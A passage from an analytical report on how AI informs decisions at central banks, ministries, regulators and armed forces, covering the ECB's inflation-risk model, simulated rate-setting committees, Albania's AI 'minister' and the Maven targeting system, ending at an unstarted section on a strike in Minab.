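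| Announcement | The bank publishes and explains the decision | Researchers at the Bank of France linked news around rate meetings to swings in exchange rates |

Several of these are research projects, not routine tools, and nearly all of them only inform people (level 1). In the Italian test, more educated readers who knew the bulletin well tended to prefer summaries written by people. Committee members are that kind of reader, which is a reason for care when using AI to brief them.

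### The ECB's model of inflation risk

The best-documented example is a model that ECB staff have used since the end of 2022 to help prepare rate decisions. Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*, described it in April. It is a "quantile regression forest", an older kind of machine learning than a language model, and it works roughly as follows:

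1. Staff give the model 60 variables that cover inflation expectations, costs, economic activity and financial conditions.
2. The model builds many decision trees. Each tree sorts past periods into groups by asking, for example, whether wages were growing faster than a certain rate.
3. The model finds the group that today's conditions belong to in each tree. A past period gets more weight the more often it shares a group with today.
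4. The inflation that followed those past periods, weighted in this way, gives a probability for every possible level of inflation.

If *wᵢ* is the weight on past period *i*, and the weights add up to 1, the chance that inflation will exceed some level *y* is:

- P(inflation > *y*) = the sum of *wᵢ* over all past periods that were followed by inflation above *y*

Suppose the ECB's main forecast, or baseline, is 2%. If periods with 70% of the weight led to inflation above 2%, and periods with 12% of the weight led to inflation above 3%, the model gives a 70% chance that inflation will beat the baseline and a 12% chance that it will beat it by more than a percentage point. (These numbers are invented.)

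The ECB's published chart shows the range between the model's 16th and 84th percentiles. When the ECB's projection is at the bottom of that range, the model gives an 84% chance that inflation will be higher than projected. In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, most or all of the range lay above the ECB's projections for core inflation, which excludes energy and food. Core inflation was then 0.2 percentage points higher than projected.

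That result is encouraging, but it covers only one year, and two of the blog post's four authors helped develop the model. Staff update the model several times a quarter, while the ECB publishes projections once a quarter, so some of the model's advantage may come from fresher data. A standard forest of this kind also cannot predict inflation higher than any in its training data.

ECB staff use the model alongside conventional economic models, tests of how shocks such as a jump in oil prices would change the forecast, and surveys of their own experts. The Governing Council, not the model, sets the interest rate, and it has to weigh the risk of high inflation against the harm of bringing inflation down. A strong warning signal from the model can still change where the discussion starts.

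### What the surveys measured

Survey results seem to differ on how much central banks use AI. In November 2025, NDTV's *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI, Struggling To Quit The Dollar* reported on a survey by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a think tank. More than 60% of respondents said AI did not yet support their core operations. But Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) found in *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* that 88% of central banks were already using generative AI.

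Both can be true, because a central bank whose programmers use a coding assistant counts toward the 88% even if AI does nothing for its core operations. Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues also found that most projects were still pilots, and respondents expected AI to affect monetary policy less than cyber security, statistics or research.

When the respondents referred to "core operations", they were probably thinking mostly about how they invest their reserves, rather than about setting interest rates. OMFIF's working group consisted of ten central banks that manage about $6.5 trillion in assets, and its report contrasted routine analysis with risk management and building portfolios.

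The 88% figure comes from the Irving Fisher Committee's autumn 2024 survey. The survey appears again in the committee's 2026 bulletin, as Naudon (2025), in *IFC survey on central banks' use of AI and ML*, and the BIS used its results in the G20 report. All three publications draw on the same survey, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

More recent figures from the trade publication Central Banking vary widely between departments. *Benchmarks data reveals AI use gap in risk management* (2026) covers risk managers, and *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) covers the officials who oversee banks.

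| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Irving Fisher Committee, autumn 2024 | Central banks in 60 jurisdictions | 88% use generative AI |
| OMFIF, November 2025 | A working group of ten central banks | Over 60% say AI does not yet support core operations |
| Central Banking, 2026 | 48 central banks, about their risk departments | 39.6% use no AI |
| Central Banking, 2026 | 35 supervisory authorities | About 74% use AI, up from 24% in 2025 |

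Some of the jump among supervisors may reflect a change in who answered, but it suggests that figures from 2024 are badly out of date. AI is also changing economics departments, which do most of the work behind rate decisions. Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026) gives AI's impact on their work an average score of three out of five, almost 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024. But Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI* (2026) found that economists at 31 central banks still preferred traditional models for forecasting, with AI as an addition.

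### Simulated committees

Some researchers have built AI versions of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve. In *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026), a language model plays each of the 12 voting members, using the member's biography, speeches and past leanings. The simulated members read economic data, discuss the economy and state their preferred rates. The chair proposes a rate, and the members vote. If a majority rejects the proposal, the median of their preferred rates takes effect.

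*A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (Helm and Dassori, 2026) instead asked AI versions of 17 current committee members about policy, then used the tone of their answers to predict each decision. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulated a smaller committee with three types of member. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a rise, a cut or no change.

| Simulation | Meetings | Correct | A simple rule for comparison |
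|---|---|---|---|
| Kazinnik and Sinclair | 218, from 2000 to June 2026 | 90.8% | Always predict no change: 66.1% |
| Helm and Dassori | 32, from 2022 to 2025 | 69% | Repeat the last decision: 78% |
| Hou and colleagues | 16, from 2023 to 2024 | 93.75% | Always predict no change: 56.25% |

The comparison with simple rules matters because central banks often make the same decision several times in a row. Helm and Dassori's index was less accurate than a rule that always predicts a repeat of the last decision, and it never predicted a cut. It did predict two of the seven changes of direction, none of which that rule could predict. When the researchers asked the AI members to vote directly, the result was right only 53% of the time. Hou and colleagues' system predicted 15 of 16 meetings correctly, but its inputs included financial markets' implied probabilities for each outcome, so it may partly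 have repeated the market's forecast.

Kazinnik and Sinclair had the most impressive result, an average error of 8.3 basis points (0.083 percentage points). But before each meeting, they gave the simulation the actual current rate and the committee's last statement, so earlier mistakes could not build up. Holm-Hadulla (2026), who works on monetary policy at the ECB, noted in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* that an earlier version was much less accurate without this information, and that real committees also decide what to say about future rates and whether to buy bonds.

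The language model may also have memorized the answers. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked it directly, it correctly recalled 97.2% of the Fed's past decisions. They argue that the simulation did not rely on this memory, because its average error was similar for meetings before (8.2 basis points) and after (9.1 basis points) the model's training data ended. But the simulation got the direction right in 180 of the first 195 meetings and only 18 of the latest 23, nearly all of which came after the training data ended. The later meetings may instead have been harder to predict, since the simulation's record for 2015–2019 was about as poor.

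A close match with the Fed would not show that AI sets rates well, because a perfect copy would also copy the Fed's mistakes. The rate also depends on which committee the AI copies. Kazinnik and Sinclair imagined a period of rising unemployment and stubborn inflation, then replaced four of the 12 members with past officials. On identical data, the rate ended the year at 4.06% with four who favoured higher rates and at 2.38% with four who favoured lower ones. Whoever wrote the personalities of an AI committee's members would therefore be making a major decision about monetary policy.

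The simulated members also responded to political pressure. When the simulation included the president's public demand for a one-point cut, the final rate fell by about a tenth of a point, although the demand contained no economic information. Human members may give way too, but outsiders could easily try to influence an AI committee that reads the news.

### Secrecy and explanation

Central banks have good reason to be careful even with AI that only informs decisions. A trader could make a fortune from an early look at a forecast or a draft announcement, so staff can't safely paste either into a public chatbot. Central Banking's *Privacy and security seen as top AI risk* (2026) reports that central banks rank privacy and security as the biggest risk of using AI. They can reduce this risk by running smaller models on their own computers, though these models are usually less capable and the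 hardware is expensive.

Central banks also have to explain their decisions. If people believe inflation will fall, they ask for smaller pay rises and firms raise prices less, which helps bring inflation down. A committee that could only say its model recommended a higher rate would probably persuade fewer people. The BIS warns that accurate machine-learning models can be hard to explain, and it cites a survey in which American households trusted generative AI less than humans to handle public policy. The ECB's model partly avoids this problem because staff can see which variables drive its warnings. In 2025, these were mainly wages and the prices firms expected to charge.

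### How shared models could worsen a crisis

A less familiar danger is that many banks could react to bad news in the same way because they use the same AI. Suppose a rumour spreads that a large bank is in trouble. Models at other banks recommend holding cash, so those banks stop lending to one another. Banks that run short of cash have to sell bonds, which pushes bond prices down. The models then respond to the falling prices, as they did to the rumour, by recommending that banks raise more cash, which leads to further sales.

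Ten banks might each have a model that recommends selling on 5% of days. If the models worked independently, all ten would recommend selling on the same day about once in ten trillion days. If the banks shared one model, this would happen on one day in 20, although no single bank would sell more often. Real banks fall somewhere in between, since they all read the same news.

The central bank is supposed to notice such a panic and lend to sound banks that need cash. If its staff relied on the same model as the banks, they might make the same mistake and conclude that the sales were justified.

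There is some evidence that financial institutions depend on the same suppliers. *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (Seers, 2026) reports that 69% of respondents to a University of Cambridge survey, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026, relied on OpenAI. OpenAI's models were also the most popular among central banks in a BIS survey, according to Central Banking's *Artificial intelligence* news page.

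But a bank that uses OpenAI's models to write software may trade with a different system. The survey shows that an outage at OpenAI would affect many institutions, but it doesn't show that they would all sell the same bonds. Central banks could test for that more serious danger by giving the systems banks use the same imaginary crisis and comparing their recommendations.

### The case for moving faster

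A central bank that avoided AI would still be exposed to a crisis that other people's AI had made worse. Its staff might also understand the banks' systems less well and notice trouble later. The BIS told the G20 that central banks urgently need to "raise their game", and its former head, Agustín Carstens, has said they are "lagging behind" on technology. Seers reports that financial authorities trail the firms they oversee.

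A central bank can get most of the benefits of AI without giving up any authority. The ECB has used its model since the end of 2022 without changing who votes. The BIS expects most central banks to start with AI assistants for staff and to prepare for agents that could later take over narrowly defined tasks.

The evidence for AI's judgment is weakest in emergencies, when speed matters most and a central bank might want AI to act for it. Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation made its largest error in March 2020, when the Fed cut rates by a full percentage point at an emergency meeting as the pandemic spread. It predicted a rate of 0.78%, while the Fed chose about 0.13%. A central bank could instead use AI to detect trouble a few hours earlier, giving its officials more time to decide.

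## Ministries, regulators and legislatures

Most of the AI that civilian governments publicly list is used for administration, which means applying policies to particular cases, such as benefit claims or visa applications. AI influences policy choices, such as who qualifies for a benefit or which rules to repeal, mainly through drafts, summaries and lists of options. Governments record these uses much less carefully.

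### What governments count

For the Center for Data Innovation's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index* (2026), the research company Public First surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries. More than 70% use AI, but only 18% think governments use it effectively (Castro, 2026, *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI*). Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored the index. Both figures suit Google, because the first makes AI look like a normal office tool and the second suggests that governments need better tools and training. The figures may still be accurate, but they don't show what officials used AI for.

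Governments' own lists count projects instead of people. In New Zealand, 59 public organisations reported 545 uses of AI in 2026, up from 272 uses at 70 organisations in the previous survey, according to the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*. Only 167 were in operation, three times as many as before. Administration and digital technology were the most common areas. Policy, communications and project management were in the next group. The agency's summary gives no number for policy uses, which could include anything from shortening a paper to recommending a tax.

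The United States has the longest list of government AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 710 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, when 41 agencies reported. Some of the growth probably came from clearer instructions about what to report. Agencies also disagree about what counts as a use, and a few listed ordinary statistical programming languages. Of the uses with a reported status, nearly 60% were at the pilot stage or earlier. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report.

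### Administration and policy in the American list

The American inventories have no category for AI uses that involve policy choices, so nobody can calculate the share of such uses from them. Brookings' breakdown by purpose mostly describes administration. About 54% of the Justice Department's uses support law enforcement, 45% of the Department of Veterans Affairs' support health care, and 52% of the Social Security Administration's support services and benefits.

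The closest official measure is the "high-impact" label, which applies when AI is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects. In 2025 it covered 445 uses, or 12.3% of the list. Most such decisions concern one person at a time, so the label is a poor guide to AI's influence on policy. It could also leave out AI whose advice officials nearly always follow. The previous year's label covered AI that "significantly" influenced an outcome. When the wording changed, 32 uses lost the label, more than half of them because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

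The descriptions don't help much either. Most are a single sentence, according to *AI Use by the US Government*, a June 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security. In one entry, an office in the health department hired Palantir to scan grant applications and flag those that conflict with the administration's priorities. Flagging applications is administrative work, and people chose the priorities. But if they wrote them in general terms, the software has to settle the borderline cases, and its answers could add up to a policy that nobody wrote down. A reader of the inventory can't tell whether officials study the flagged applications or just reject them.

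Schneier and Sanders argue that objections to this system are really about the policy, since agencies are supposed to follow executive orders. They also cite useful administrative tools, such as the 70 on the list that translate for officers when no interpreter is available. The State Department has ended one of the few listed programs that clearly informed policy. It forecast mass killings of civilians to help prevent conflicts.

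### What slows agencies down

Brookings found that agencies lack staff who understand AI, managers avoid risk, purchasing and budget rules suit slower-changing technology, and the public distrusts AI. Just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills. Only 17% of Americans expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next two decades. Brookings also suggests that the government made staff more hesitant by linking AI to job cuts.

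Agencies start planning a budget about 18 months before the financial year begins. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's recent figures suggest, they will double five times in that period. By the time an agency could spend the money, AI systems would be able to do tasks 32 times as long as when planning began. A law on government paperwork can also add six to nine months to a survey asking the public for feedback.

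These barriers mostly delay systems that an agency has to buy, test and connect to its records. They do little to stop an official from asking an already approved chatbot for three options on housing policy.

New Zealand's experience suggests that the barriers can fall. For the first time, its agencies reported significantly fewer problems with staff skills, security and internal support. Public acceptance and the reliability of AI remained harder to deal with.

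### Writing and repealing rules

A regulator's rules can bind millions of people, so drafting them is closer to a major decision than processing claims is. In the United States, an agency usually makes or repeals a rule in six steps:

1. Officials decide what to change and check what the law allows.
2. Staff draft the text and the reasons for it.
3. The White House reviews the most significant drafts.
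4. The agency publishes the proposal and invites comments.
5. The agency answers the main objections, and a senior official approves the final rule.
6. Opponents can challenge it in court.

AI can help choose the rules, draft them and sort the comments without changing who approves the result.

In July 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, had built an AI tool to choose regulations to cut. The tool would examine about 200,000 federal rules and pick out those that no law required. According to an internal presentation, DOGE aimed to eliminate about half of the 200,000 by January 2026, and the housing department had already used the tool to reach decisions on 1,083 sections of its rules in under two weeks.

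If one official had approved all of those decisions over ten eight-hour days, each would have received less than four and a half minutes. A team could have spent longer on each, but reviewers with so little time can easily end up approving whatever is on the shortlist. The most political choice came earlier, when people told the tool what to look for. A safety rule can save lives even if no law requires it, so a search for rules that prevent many deaths would have produced a very different list.

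The White House said at the time that it had not approved any single plan. In November 2025 Reuters reported that DOGE no longer existed as a central body, but that one of its former staff was building similar tools for the White House budget office. The official inventories leave out AI deployed through DOGE, as Brookings notes, so they can't show how many repeals began with the tool.

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini write most of the text of its rules, so that a draft could reach the White House within 30 days. The department had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. Officials would still have to approve each rule after public comment. But agencies also have to defend their reasons in court, which is harder if a model wrote them and the staff never worked through them.

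In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which was to link the country's laws to court rulings and public services and use AI to suggest amendments. The government predicted this would make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The cabinet still proposes federal laws, and the rulers of the seven emirates ratify them before the president signs. The partly elected national council can suggest changes but can't block a law, so a draft the cabinet supports faces fewer obstacles than it would in most parliaments.

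None of these plans would let AI bring a rule into force. They would put AI at level 2 or 3, depending on how much staff rework its list or text. Rule-making is one of the easier places to measure AI's influence, because an agency could publish the AI's first draft beside the final rule to show how much had changed.

Some legal work leaves AI less room to influence policy. Albania has used AI to translate its laws and align them with those of the European Union, which it hopes to join. The EU has already decided most of what the aligned laws must achieve, though ministers may still choose how. In Britain, the prime minister's data science team has used AI to help analyse the country's laws, according to *Rewiring the State* (Mulgrew, 2026). Finding two laws that contradict each other is level 1 work, while proposing which one to repeal is level 2.

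The choice of model can matter too. Brookings describes an executive order that threatens federal contracts for language models with built-in "ideological biases or social agendas", and doubts that anyone can build a truly neutral one. An administration that defines neutrality for its suppliers may therefore shape the drafts their models write for its agencies, even on subjects no minister has considered.

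### Albania's AI minister

Albania seemed ready to go much further when its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI assistant called Diella as minister for public procurement (the government's purchasing of goods and services) on 11 September 2025. Diella would assess every bid independently and make public tenders "100% free of corruption", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). If Diella had chosen winners without human approval, it would have been at level 5, deciding contracts that can be worth tens of millions of dollars.

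Diella was already in use as a chatbot on the government's website, and it had less legal standing than its title of minister suggests. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree approving the 16-member cabinet didn't list Diella. The decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister".

The constitutional objection is that Article 100, according to DW, requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister has to answer to citizens, which an algorithm can't do. The government replied through a video of the avatar that Rama showed in parliament, in which Diella's synthetic voice said the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", as Semini (2025) reported in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*. This didn't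 address Hazizaj's objection about responsibility, but the decree had already done so by making Rama responsible.

More than a year later, there was still no sign that Diella had awarded a tender. In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (May 2026), Brojka wrote that the state's digital agency, AKSHI, was expected to buy a different AI system for procurement, and judged Rama's announcement to be close to public relations. In August, Rama's position was that Diella would "eventually" help evaluate tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

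In November the government presented a new system of centralised purchasing. Rama said that work on its software was about to begin and that Diella was being prepared to help at every stage, including technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government Media and Information Agency's account of the speech, adds that people will keep making the decisions. The plan had therefore dropped from level 5 to level 2 or 3. Kokonozi (2026) reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second assistant, "Gjoni", was also coming.

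The starting date for using AI in procurement is unclear. In October the economy minister expected its use to begin that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026). In an undated government statement, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the same minister was aiming for the autumn of "next year".

Meanwhile, people kept running the large tenders. In August 2026 a state-owned health operator invited bids for a four-year contract, worth about $45 million, to provide kidney dialysis in five cities. The only bidder won on 10 September. The authorities cancelled the tender about two weeks later because of serious errors in its documents. Albanian Daily News' *Albania Cancels $45 Million Hemodialysis Tender After Sole Bidder Was Declared Winner* (2026) attributes these steps to public bodies and not to Diella.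 A system with no cabinet post might have been useful here for checking the tender documents before publication.

Experts from the German Council on Foreign Relations gave a more favourable assessment, finding that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial (cited by the news site Charter97, 2026). They published this in December, almost a year before Rama described the system as still in preparation, so it is unclear which decisions they meant. Procurement may well have improved for other reasons. According to Rama, the share of tenders without open competition fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year, after more than a decade of reforms.

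Diella's origins also raise a doubt about using AI against corruption. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, which built Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The courts have not yet ruled. But someone who controls a bid-scoring system could rig every tender at once, while someone bribing officials usually has to do it one tender at a time.

The training data could skew contract awards even if everyone who runs the system is honest. Brojka warns that a model trained on past awards may learn the preferences of corrupt officials. For example, if a construction firm won eight of its last ten contracts through bribery, the model might learn to favor similar bids.

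Albania's procurement law may matter more than the avatar. Amendments passed in 2024 allow AI to help draft tender documents, support digital auctions and monitor contracts. Under the amendments, a system could also freeze and unfreeze tenders automatically after complaints. A system that could freeze a $45 million contract without human approval would have more authority than Diella has ever had. According to Brojka, the amendments don't settle which institution would be liable if something went wrong.

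### Sorting what the public sends in

Governments often consult the public before they change a policy. If 30,000 people respond, about 25 analysts need three months to analyse the answers and write a report, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Definitions, digital and distance*. That is roughly 20 responses per analyst each working day.

The British government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to speed this up. It uses a language model to find the main themes in the responses, and was in early testing when Civil Service World's *Why the policy profession must embrace AI* described it. The incubator claims that automation could save most of the £80 million the government spends on such analysis. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's essay *Harder, better, faster, stronger* reports this claim and accepts that the tool would save thousands of hours, but objects that it favours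 counting over reading. The essay argues that officials could miss the one story that would have changed their minds, and would lose the cumulative effect of reading what people wrote.

Suppose a government consults on new bus routes and receives 30,000 responses. Of these, 12,000 complain about fares and three mention that a bridge on one route is too weak to carry a bus. A list of the most common themes would put fares at the top and might leave out the bridge, although the weak bridge is the better reason to change the plan.

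Reading a random sample would only partly solve this. If analysts read 500 responses themselves, they would have a 99% chance of seeing a theme that appears in 1% of responses, but only about a 5% chance of seeing any of the three warnings about the bridge. Also reading the responses that the model couldn't fit into a theme would improve their chances, assuming the model recognised the warnings as unusual.

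Human analysts make similar mistakes, especially after reading many responses in a day. The same essay concedes that imagining officials free to follow any story that moves them idealises consultation. The fair comparison is therefore between Consult and a tired team with a deadline, and Consult could do better than that team if the government spent some of the savings on reading the unusual responses.

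People may also change what they write once they know AI will read it. *Definitions, digital and distance* asks whether they would try to game the tool, much as website owners try to rise in search results. A campaign could use a language model to write thousands of differently worded letters that make the same point. An official who saw only the themes might mistake the letters for thousands of independent opinions.

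The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Public policymaking from AI to decomputing* rejects the whole approach. It warns that governments could use AI to simulate broad consultation, either by inventing interpretations of people's responses or by replacing real people with AI-generated ones. Consult analyses responses from real people, but its interpretations could still be wrong. More fundamentally, the essay argues that AI can't be responsible to the people whose views it processes. A minister can be responsible to them, but only if someone can tell the minister what they said.

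AI can also help governments hear from more people. Schneier and Sanders report that California and Washington, DC, have used AI platforms to hold large public deliberations about AI. This gives people a chance to influence policy before officials draft it, when it is easier to change.

### Briefing ministers and legislators

Redbox, another of the incubator's tools, lets officials upload documents for a language model to use in its answers. It is named after the red cases in which British ministers take home their papers. It began as an attempt to help ministers' private offices, whose staff may have to read a 200-page regulatory document and advise on it. The first version didn't meet their needs, and fixing it took the team about six months and a major reset, according to Apolitical's *How to cut through the AI hype and build real solutions*. The Institute for Government, a British think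 tank, expects later tools to include agents that could search for good evidence on a subject such as benefits reform and combine it.

Civil Service World quotes an official who used an AI tool to summarise 50 documents in seconds, a task that would normally take a full day. Officials who use AI this way can consider far more evidence, but they have not read the documents themselves.

When officials use AI to analyse documents, their choice of method influences the result. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, at the University of Cambridge, analysed 63 United Nations texts in four ways. The methods open to officials range from pasting a document into a chatbot to running a whole archive through a commercial model. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) reports that Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing between the methods. Someone has to weigh speed, cost, depth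 and oversight, and that choice affects which evidence the government acts on. In most ministries it probably looks like a choice of software, so a junior official may make it without telling anyone.

Policy Atlas, another British tool, comes closer to the policy choice itself. The innovation charity Nesta built it to find and combine evidence about policies from around the world. Nesta has tested it on live questions in government departments, with 40 users at the Department of Health and Social Care, according to *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026). The paper describes scoping options at the start of a policy as one of the most promising uses. This could bring in a successful idea from another country that nobody in the department knew about, but it could also narrow the choice to policies that researchers have already studied,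 which would put new ideas at a disadvantage.

Legislatures receive material written with AI from their own members and from government departments. Swedish members of parliament have used chatbots to help write hundreds of motions. In June 2026 a reader's comment under Schneier and Sanders' essay quoted an Ars Technica report that the Pentagon was using AI to write reports that Congress requires. Such reports help Congress check how the military spends its money, and it was unclear how the Pentagon reviewed them for errors. If congressional staff also used AI to summarise the reports, a mistake could carry over into the summary without anyone reading the full text.

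### Whether AI would make policy better

Laura Gilbert, who used to lead the Incubator for AI, argues that critics should compare AI with how governments make policy now. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) describes seeing four men from the same school create a policy overnight in Downing Street, over pizza and beer, to be announced the next morning. Gilbert says that when policies fail, it is nearly always because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed their flaws.

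The main example is a £3.7 billion reform of probation, the supervision of offenders outside prison. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice handed low- and medium-risk cases to 21 private companies and tied their pay to results, without a pilot. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. But data on reoffending took two years to arrive, and nobody could link it to a particular company. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who reoffended committed 22% more offences each, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million.

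An AI system that knew how the contracts worked could probably have spotted the problem with the data in minutes, but so could the people involved. Gilbert writes that the ministry went ahead over the objections of probation staff, and that a parliamentary committee warned in 2016 that the payment model couldn't work. The ministry had warnings but little reason to listen to them. Advice from AI might have been harder to dismiss as self-interested than advice from staff whose jobs were changing, but a determined minister could still have ignored it.

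Gilbert's second example makes a better case for AI. In 2022 the ministry told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents", apparently without looking at 60 years of research on how labels affect people. Gilbert admits that no study shows that the word "resident" reduces reoffending. But the research suggests that negative labels make others expect a person to reoffend, and that people who feel stigmatised are more likely to reoffend. An AI tool could have given the minister this evidence and its limits the same afternoon. The minister might still have issued the order, since it was partly meant to sound tough.

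## Armed forces and national security

AI is more involved in life-and-death decisions in the armed forces than anywhere else in government. In the war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, American officers have used AI to find targets, rank them and match them with weapons. Their commander says humans make the final decisions, but American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day.

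### Going to war and choosing targets

President Trump made the political decision to go to war with Iran. Officers then made thousands of smaller decisions about what to attack. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) describes the use of AI only in these smaller decisions.

AI could have affected the decision to go to war with Iran. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reports that the military has used Anthropic's Claude to analyse targets and simulate battlefield scenarios. If simulations made a war look quick and cheap, they could have made the president more willing to start one. To find out, an investigator would need to see what advisers showed him before 28 February.

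Fast targeting may also give leaders too much confidence once a war has started. An AI system can suggest which radar station to hit next without predicting whether the strikes will make a government give in. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was nearly used up, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that sailed through the Strait of Hormuz.

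The other documented cases also concern choices within a conflict. According to the Brennan Center, the American military has used the same targeting system in Iraq, Syria, Ukraine and Yemen, and reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Media investigations found that Israeli forces in Gaza did too little to confirm targets that AI recommended, partly because analysts were under great pressure to approve them quickly.

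### How the Maven Smart System works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone video that its analysts had no time to watch. Google, an early partner, left the next year after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The project's best-known product is the Maven Smart System, which military staff use to follow a battle and plan strikes. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the system has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from 20,000 users in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

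*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (CSIS and Klare, 2026) describes the main steps. The right-hand column gives the nearest level of influence.

| Step | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Combining data | The system puts satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted messages on one map | 1 |
| Proposing targets | Image-recognition models label possible targets, and analysts check the labels | 2 |
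| Ranking targets | The system lists targets by type, such as radar stations, and by strategic importance | 3 |
| Setting out options | The system ranks the forces that could carry out a strike, using distance, time and fuel | 3 |
| Approval | An officer picks an option and orders the strike | People decide |
| Checking the results | The system reviews damage reports and produces a new list of targets | 1, then 3 |

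Language models let officers question Maven in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Together, those would be a fiftyfold gain, but CSIS estimates that only ten times as many targets were struck on the first day as had been possible before Maven. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft are available, which faster targeting doesn't change.

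CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its explainer relies partly on Pentagon demonstrations and Palantir's own documents, and gives several figures for speed but none for accuracy. The Brennan Center cites a report that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly identified tanks about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. Those figures are two years old, and a radar station that has stood in the same place for years is easier to identify than a moving tank. Still, errors in the labels make any ranking based on them less reliable.

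Admiral Cooper said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allows weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, provided that senior officials first review whether the weapons leave "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Brennan Center points out that human decisions about where and how to use such a weapon may be enough to meet this standard. The Pentagon could therefore move some weapons to level 5 under its existing rules.

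Time pressure, the large number of decisions and few legal barriers all favour handing targeting to AI early, but the results of targeting are only partly measurable. Officers can count strikes within hours, but they may need months to learn whether the strikes hit the right buildings and years to learn whether the strikes achieved anything.

Even in the armed forces, AI spreads faster in some areas than in others. CSET studied two other jobs that AI could speed up: supplying ammunition to artillery units and planning each day's flights, which now follows a 72-hour timeline. The main obstacle was data rather than software, because much of the information is in slides and spreadsheets that belong to individual units. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this kind of delay.

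### How much time each target gets

The pace of the first day limits how carefully anyone could have reviewed the targets that day:

- 24 hours × 60 minutes × 60 seconds = 86,400 seconds
- 86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 targets = about 86 seconds per target

If 20 people reviewed different targets at the same time, each would have had 20 times as long, or about 29 minutes per target. The team size of 20 is an assumption based on exercises in 2023 and 2024. In those exercises, a cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many more people may have reviewed targets in Iran.

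The result also depends on how the team worked:

| Assumption | Time per target |
|---|---|
| One person reviews every target in turn | 86 seconds |
| 20 people review in parallel for 24 hours without a break | 29 minutes |
| 20 people work 12-hour shifts, ten at a time | 14 minutes |
| 20 people start 30 days before the war and work eight hours a day | 4.8 hours |

The last row may be the most accurate for many first-day targets, because planners can study a fixed site long before a war. Speed probably matters more for targets that officers add during the fighting, when Maven can produce a new list within minutes. Over the first 38 days, American forces struck an average of one target about every four minutes, which would give each of 20 reviewers about 84 minutes per target.

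How the reviewers spend their time also matters. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that before these tools, staff spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that was true of the cell in 2003, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. Even if Maven did all the gathering, a cell of 20 would have a third of that capacity. So either Maven speeds up analysis or does some of it, or some analysis no longer gets done. This is only a rough check, because Cukor was speaking loosely and not about that cell, but it is a reason to doubt that Maven saves time only on clerical work.

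National security practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ranked AI speeding up decisions beyond human command as the top military risk.

### The strike on the school in Minab

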